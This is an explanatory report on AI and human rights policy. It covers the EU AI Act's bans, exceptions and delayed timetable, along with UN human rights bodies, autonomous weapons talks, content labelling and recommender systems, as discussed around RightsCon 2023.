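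Lenaers's figure shows that speed matters, but not that face recognition would have found the children. Vitanov, speaking before him and expecting the EPP to argue that such systems catch criminals, had said that anyone who wants to hide from them will find a way. That may be true of terrorists, but it hardly applies to a missing child. EDRi's better objection was that to find a child within three hours, police need the cameras and software in place before the child disappears, so even a rare exception is a reason to build a permanent system. Court approval then becomes the main safeguard against wider use. Whether it is enough depends on how often judges refuse, which nobody could know in 2023.

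The outcome was weaker for recorded footage. The Parliament had wanted to limit such searches to serious crimes and require a court's permission beforehand. The final law lets police search for suspects in any criminal offence and gives them up to 48 hours to request approval. They need no approval for the initial identification of an unknown suspect.

### The other demands

The final Act contains eight bans, up from four in the Commission's draft. Companies may not, for example, scrape faces from the internet to build recognition databases. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a scholarly chapter, gives some of the credit for the increase to groups such as EDRi and Access Now, which it says played an important role in safeguarding fundamental rights.

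The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its summary of the June text, lists bans on emotion recognition in workplaces, schools, policing and border management. The final law bans it only in workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical and safety purposes. Dropping the other two bans is hard to defend on the evidence. EDRi argued that the technology has no sound scientific basis, and if software can't reliably read a pupil's feelings, there is no reason to trust it to read an asylum seeker's.

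Migrants gained least from the law, which contains none of the bans on migration technology that the July statement called for. It classes tools that assess the risk a migrant poses, or that help to decide asylum claims, as high-risk. Authorities must register these tools, but in a part of the database that the public can't see. The 2024 law also doesn't require the EU's large border and migration databases to comply until the end of 2030. The ban on predicting crime is narrow. Police may not judge that someone is likely to offend purely from a profile or personality traits, but they may still use software to predict which neighbourhoods will have crime.

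The 2024 law kept impact assessments in a reduced form. Article 27 requires them from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, banks that score borrowers, and insurers that price life and health cover. An ordinary employer that uses software to sort job applicants doesn't have to do one. Organisations must send the results to a regulator but don't have to consult the people affected.

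Some demands did better. After losing the June vote, disabled people obtained accessibility requirements for high-risk systems, though not for all AI. Anyone, including a campaign group, can complain to a regulator about a breach, and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions influenced by high-risk systems. The loophole in Article 6 remains, but a company can't use it for a system that profiles people. The national security exemption remains in full.

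Overall, the Act protects people better at work, at school or at the bank than when they are suspected of a crime or trying to cross a border. The July statement had warned that surveillance by police and migration authorities falls hardest on already marginalised people.

### Systemic risk

Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of the two members who steered the Act through the Parliament, opened the debate on 13 June by discussing warnings that AI could cause human extinction. He said these often came from big technology companies afraid of what they had created. Europe, he said, had meanwhile been working on existing risks rather than future ones, a focus that several speakers in San José the week before seemed to share.

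The Parliament's text regulated foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt to many purposes. It would have required their makers to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy. But it had no separate class for the most powerful models. Negotiators added one before they reached a deal in December 2023.

Under the final law, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this when training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. The maker must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

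Part of the preamble resembles the frontier-risk framing. It mentions AI help with biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same paragraph also lists harmful bias and discrimination, so negotiators did not have to choose between the two sets of concerns.

The threshold is a bigger change than the list. Vestager had praised the Act for regulating the use of technology rather than the technology itself, but a threshold for training calculations applies to a model before anyone has decided what to use it for. That makes sense for dangers that come from a model's abilities, which a list of uses such as hiring and policing would miss. It is less useful for present harms, because a small, simple program can discriminate against people on welfare.

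In practice, the emphasis has since moved towards severe dangers. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice to help companies comply with these rules. It names four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Companies must also consider threats to fundamental rights, but discrimination isn't one of the four named risks.

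### The Act in December 2026

The law entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages. In 2026 the EU changed the timetable through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the political deal to 7 May, the Parliament's approval to 16 June and the Council's to 29 June. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to begin.

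The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement against makers of general-purpose models |
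| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; marking of AI-made content by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring, policing and migration (previously August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (previously August 2027) |

The bans and the rules on general-purpose models therefore apply now, while the high-risk rules do not. This matters most to the people Amnesty's panel discussed. Negotiators had refused to ban most uses of AI in migration and made many of them high-risk instead. Until December 2027, those uses are neither banned nor subject to the high-risk duties. The limits on searching recorded footage and the general duty to assess effects on rights also apply only from that date.

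The bans have had little visible effect so far either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no regulator had announced any action under the bans a year after they took effect. Companies may have dropped the forbidden practices, but responsibility for enforcement is also split among many national bodies.

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. These standards turn the law's general requirements into instructions, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

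Critics of the Act's burden on business were also dissatisfied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the law's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, that the changes were "more cosmetic than real", and that the EU had only given itself more time.

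## Sessions on AI in surveillance, weapons and media

On 8 June, the last morning of RightsCon, a panel discussed what countries could do about other governments that use AI to watch and silence their own people. The EU AI Act does little for such people outside the EU. The host was a task force of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 30 governments that have worked together since 2011 to protect human rights online. The panel is the best-documented AI session of the week because the coalition published a summary of the discussion.

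Germany and the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which works on the laws that govern civil society, chaired the task force. Zach Lampell of ICNL moderated. The panellists were Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin; Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Felix Kroll and Nicole Manger of the German foreign ministry; and Shabnam Mojtahedi of ICNL. Three of the five worked for the task force's chairs, and all five for institutions in Germany or the United States. The coalition's summary does not attribute remarks to particular speakers.

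The panel's main worry was mass surveillance. Governments were using face recognition to track human rights defenders and stifle dissent, and authoritarian states were pioneering new techniques. Panellists also feared that deepfakes would mislead the public and undermine democratic processes. They wanted people who bring court cases over the misuse of AI to share the results so others could use them. They also asked for plainer explanations of the technology and more contact with the communities it affects.

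The panel called it essential to follow existing voluntary codes of AI ethics, but was concerned about how states implemented them and whether states would pay to find and address abuses. A harder problem is that a government that tracks its critics with cameras has little reason to follow a voluntary code. Codes may do more good in the coalition's member states, where courts and voters can hold governments to their commitments.

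The coalition's panel the day before, organised by the United States as that year's chair, was about how technology comes to be misused. The speakers included Mehwish Ansari of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and Xiao Qiang, the founder of China Digital Times. Panellists pointed to "tech solutionism", the belief that security technology can solve social and political problems, and "function creep", the use of technology beyond its original purpose. Their examples came from the Netherlands and the EU as well as China and Latin America. EDRi feared something similar to function creep when it objected to narrow exceptions for police face recognition.

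UN human rights experts had raised many of the same concerns on 2 June, three days before RightsCon opened. Their statement on the UN human rights office's site, *New and emerging technologies need urgent oversight and robust transparency* (OHCHR, 2023), warned that AI-based biometric surveillance was spreading "without the knowledge or consent of individuals". Biometric Update's *UN experts call for ‘urgent’ regulation of biometric surveillance* reported that they also condemned the use of spyware against activists and journalists, often on the pretext of national security. They wanted rules for generative AI as well, according to Radio Pakistan's *UN experts emphasize urgent need to regulate technologies to stop misuse* (2023).

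Their firmest demand, quoted in UN News' *Regulation essential to curb AI for surveillance, disinformation*, was for "urgent and strict regulatory red lines" on software said to recognise people's emotions or gender. The EU later banned emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools.

### A UN rapporteur on AI

Many of the experts behind the June statement were special rapporteurs, independent specialists whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to examine one country or subject. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, for example, covered human rights in counter-terrorism. Rapporteurs can visit countries that agree, write to governments about individual cases and report to the Council, but they can't compel anyone to act.

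The Freedom Online Coalition's panel concluded that the UN should have a special rapporteur on AI, who could raise awareness of repressive uses of the technology and help dispel misinformation about it. The June statement shows that existing rapporteurs could already take up AI, and a new one's work would overlap with that of the rapporteurs for privacy, free expression and counter-terrorism. The better argument for the post is that its holder would work mainly on AI, and victims would know whom to write to.

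The Council does not appear to have created the post since, and money may be one obstacle. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a joint civil society assessment of the Council's autumn session, reported that the UN's financial crisis had already cut resources or reporting for about a quarter of the experts who cover particular subjects.

The UN created two other bodies instead, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces both to a report by an advisory body to António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The scientific panel released a preliminary report there with evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions.

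The scientists assess evidence, and the Dialogue is a place for governments and others to talk. Neither body takes individual cases, as rapporteurs do. A journalist whom the police are tracking with AI can still write to the rapporteurs on privacy or free expression.

On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* describes it as the Council's first resolution on AI and human rights. According to the Swiss broadcaster La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), the Council wants governments to ban any AI application that doesn't respect human rights, and wants a human to check every decision that involves AI. The Council also asked the UN human rights office for a report within a year.

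Michelle Bachelet's office had already recommended a similar ban in 2021, when she was the UN's human rights chief. Her successor, Volker Türk, who spoke in San José in 2023, asked for more in September 2026. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported that he wanted governments to agree on common limits and set up independent verification of AI safety.

The resolution is weakest on the subject that most concerned the panel in San José. The groups behind the ISHR assessment welcomed the resolution's content on economic and social rights and the environment, but regretted that it didn't sufficiently address AI surveillance or freedom of assembly. UN experts had issued another warning about intrusive surveillance that spring, ahead of the RightsCon that Zambia stopped. JURIST's *UN rights experts concerned over increasing use of intrusive surveillance technologies*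 reported their worry that it was becoming a normal part of everyday life.

### Autonomous weapons

On 7 June Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, held an online workshop called "Two sides of the coin?" on what people writing rules for military AI could learn from the rules for civilian AI. The EU AI Act exempts systems that are exclusively for military use, even if they closely resemble civilian systems it regulates. The coalition wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own once activated. Sai Bourothu, Catherine Connolly and Gugu Dube of its research team led the session. Participants discussed how to protect human rights, uphold the laws of war and keep someone accountable when governments use automated decisions in defence and national security.

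The campaign links civilian and military uses of AI through what it calls "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data that is then used to make decisions that harm them. It considers autonomous weapons to be at the severe end of these harms. It is especially worried about borders, where authorities already use face recognition and risk profiles on migrants, and fears that autonomous weapons could be used there next.

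The comparison is fair in that a border system and a weapon may both match a person to a profile, and both can match the wrong person. But unlike someone whom software wrongly refuses a benefit, a person killed by a weapon cannot appeal, so the rights to an explanation and a remedy that campaigners fought for in the AI Act are not much help with weapons. The campaign insists on human control over the use of force because the decision has to be right before the weapon fires.

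Campaigners also raised the issue of autonomous weapons with other participants. Some were shocked that anyone was developing them, while others knew about the deadlock in the UN talks. The campaign told them that 90 states now wanted to negotiate a legally binding agreement. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding agreement by 2026.

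His deadline will pass without one. On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, the treaty's 128 members agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "elaborate". Julien Thoni, the conference's president, said the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states could merely regulate.

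The members did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Most states wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said armies were already using AI to choose targets.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count from halfway through the conference. That is eight more states than the campaign reported in San José, but the new figure comes from statements at one meeting, so the two may not be comparable. The number of supporters also matters less under a consensus rule. States that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty.

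### Labels and genuine footage

The Freedom Online Coalition's panel also considered labels for AI-made content an important step against misuse, if someone could find a workable technical method. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, planned a workshop for 7 June, "Labeling Generative AI as a Creative Act", on why creators dislike such labels. According to the workshop notice, people associate labels with disinformation and see them as warnings or a compliance matter. Participants would instead try to make the label an expressive part of the work. The speaker from WITNESS was shirin anlen, a media technologist. No account of the resulting labels seems to survive.

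Artists are probably more willing to disclose their use of AI if they can choose how than if they have to stamp a warning across the picture. This approach can't do much about people who set out to deceive, because a label would defeat their purpose.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies, political parties and other professional users who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. If the work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Makers of generative AI must also mark their systems' output so that software can detect that it is artificial, as far as technically feasible. That duty now covers older systems too.

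The Human Rights Council has adopted a similar global position. A Council resolution on disinformation, quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression*, called for tools such as "watermarking or labelling, where technically feasible and appropriate". The panel in San José had also attached the condition about feasibility, which is justified because people can often remove a mark by cropping or re-recording a video, and someone who runs an AI model on their own computer may be able to switch the marking off.

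Labelling fakes also doesn't prove that an unlabelled video is real. This matters to people who film abuses, because a government can dismiss their footage as AI-made. WITNESS planned a second session, "Fortifying Community Truth in the Age of Synthetic Media", for 8 June, with its executive director, Sam Gregory. The hosts wanted to discuss how generative AI could help human rights defenders and community journalists, and how to keep footage, often captured "at great risk", from being lost "in the noise of content".

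One way to defend such footage is to attach a record of when, where and on what device it was filmed, which others can check later. But that record could also lead the police to whoever filmed it. Another session with a speaker from WITNESS, on the Middle East and North Africa, was about how documenting abuses can expose the victims to arrest or torture. A system for proving that a video is genuine is therefore safe for these people only if they can use it without revealing who they are.

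### The San José Principles

Even footage that everyone accepts as genuine may reach few people, because social media platforms use software called recommender systems to choose which posts each user sees. On 6 June, Mozilla policy researcher Maximilian Gahntz was due to take part in a session called "Developing the San José Principles on content recommendation". Mozilla Foundation's *This is your handy guide to finding Mozilla at RightsCon 2023* gives no other details of the session. The guide also lists an online session on recommendation algorithms beyond social media and, on the last day, a discussion with Gahntz, Abeba Birhane and Daniel Leufer about how to release generative AI responsibly.

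The title recalls the Santa Clara Principles of 2018, in which campaigners and academics set out how transparent platforms should be about the posts they remove. The hosts in San José presumably wanted something similar for the posts that platforms promote. No San José Principles appear to have been published since, although the participants may have finished a draft privately or used it under another name.

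Mozilla Foundation's *Towards Responsible Recommending*, published separately, recommended that large platforms explain how their recommender systems work, report how much content they demote, and give independent researchers access to data. Some of these measures were already becoming law in Europe. The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and the largest ones to share data with approved researchers.
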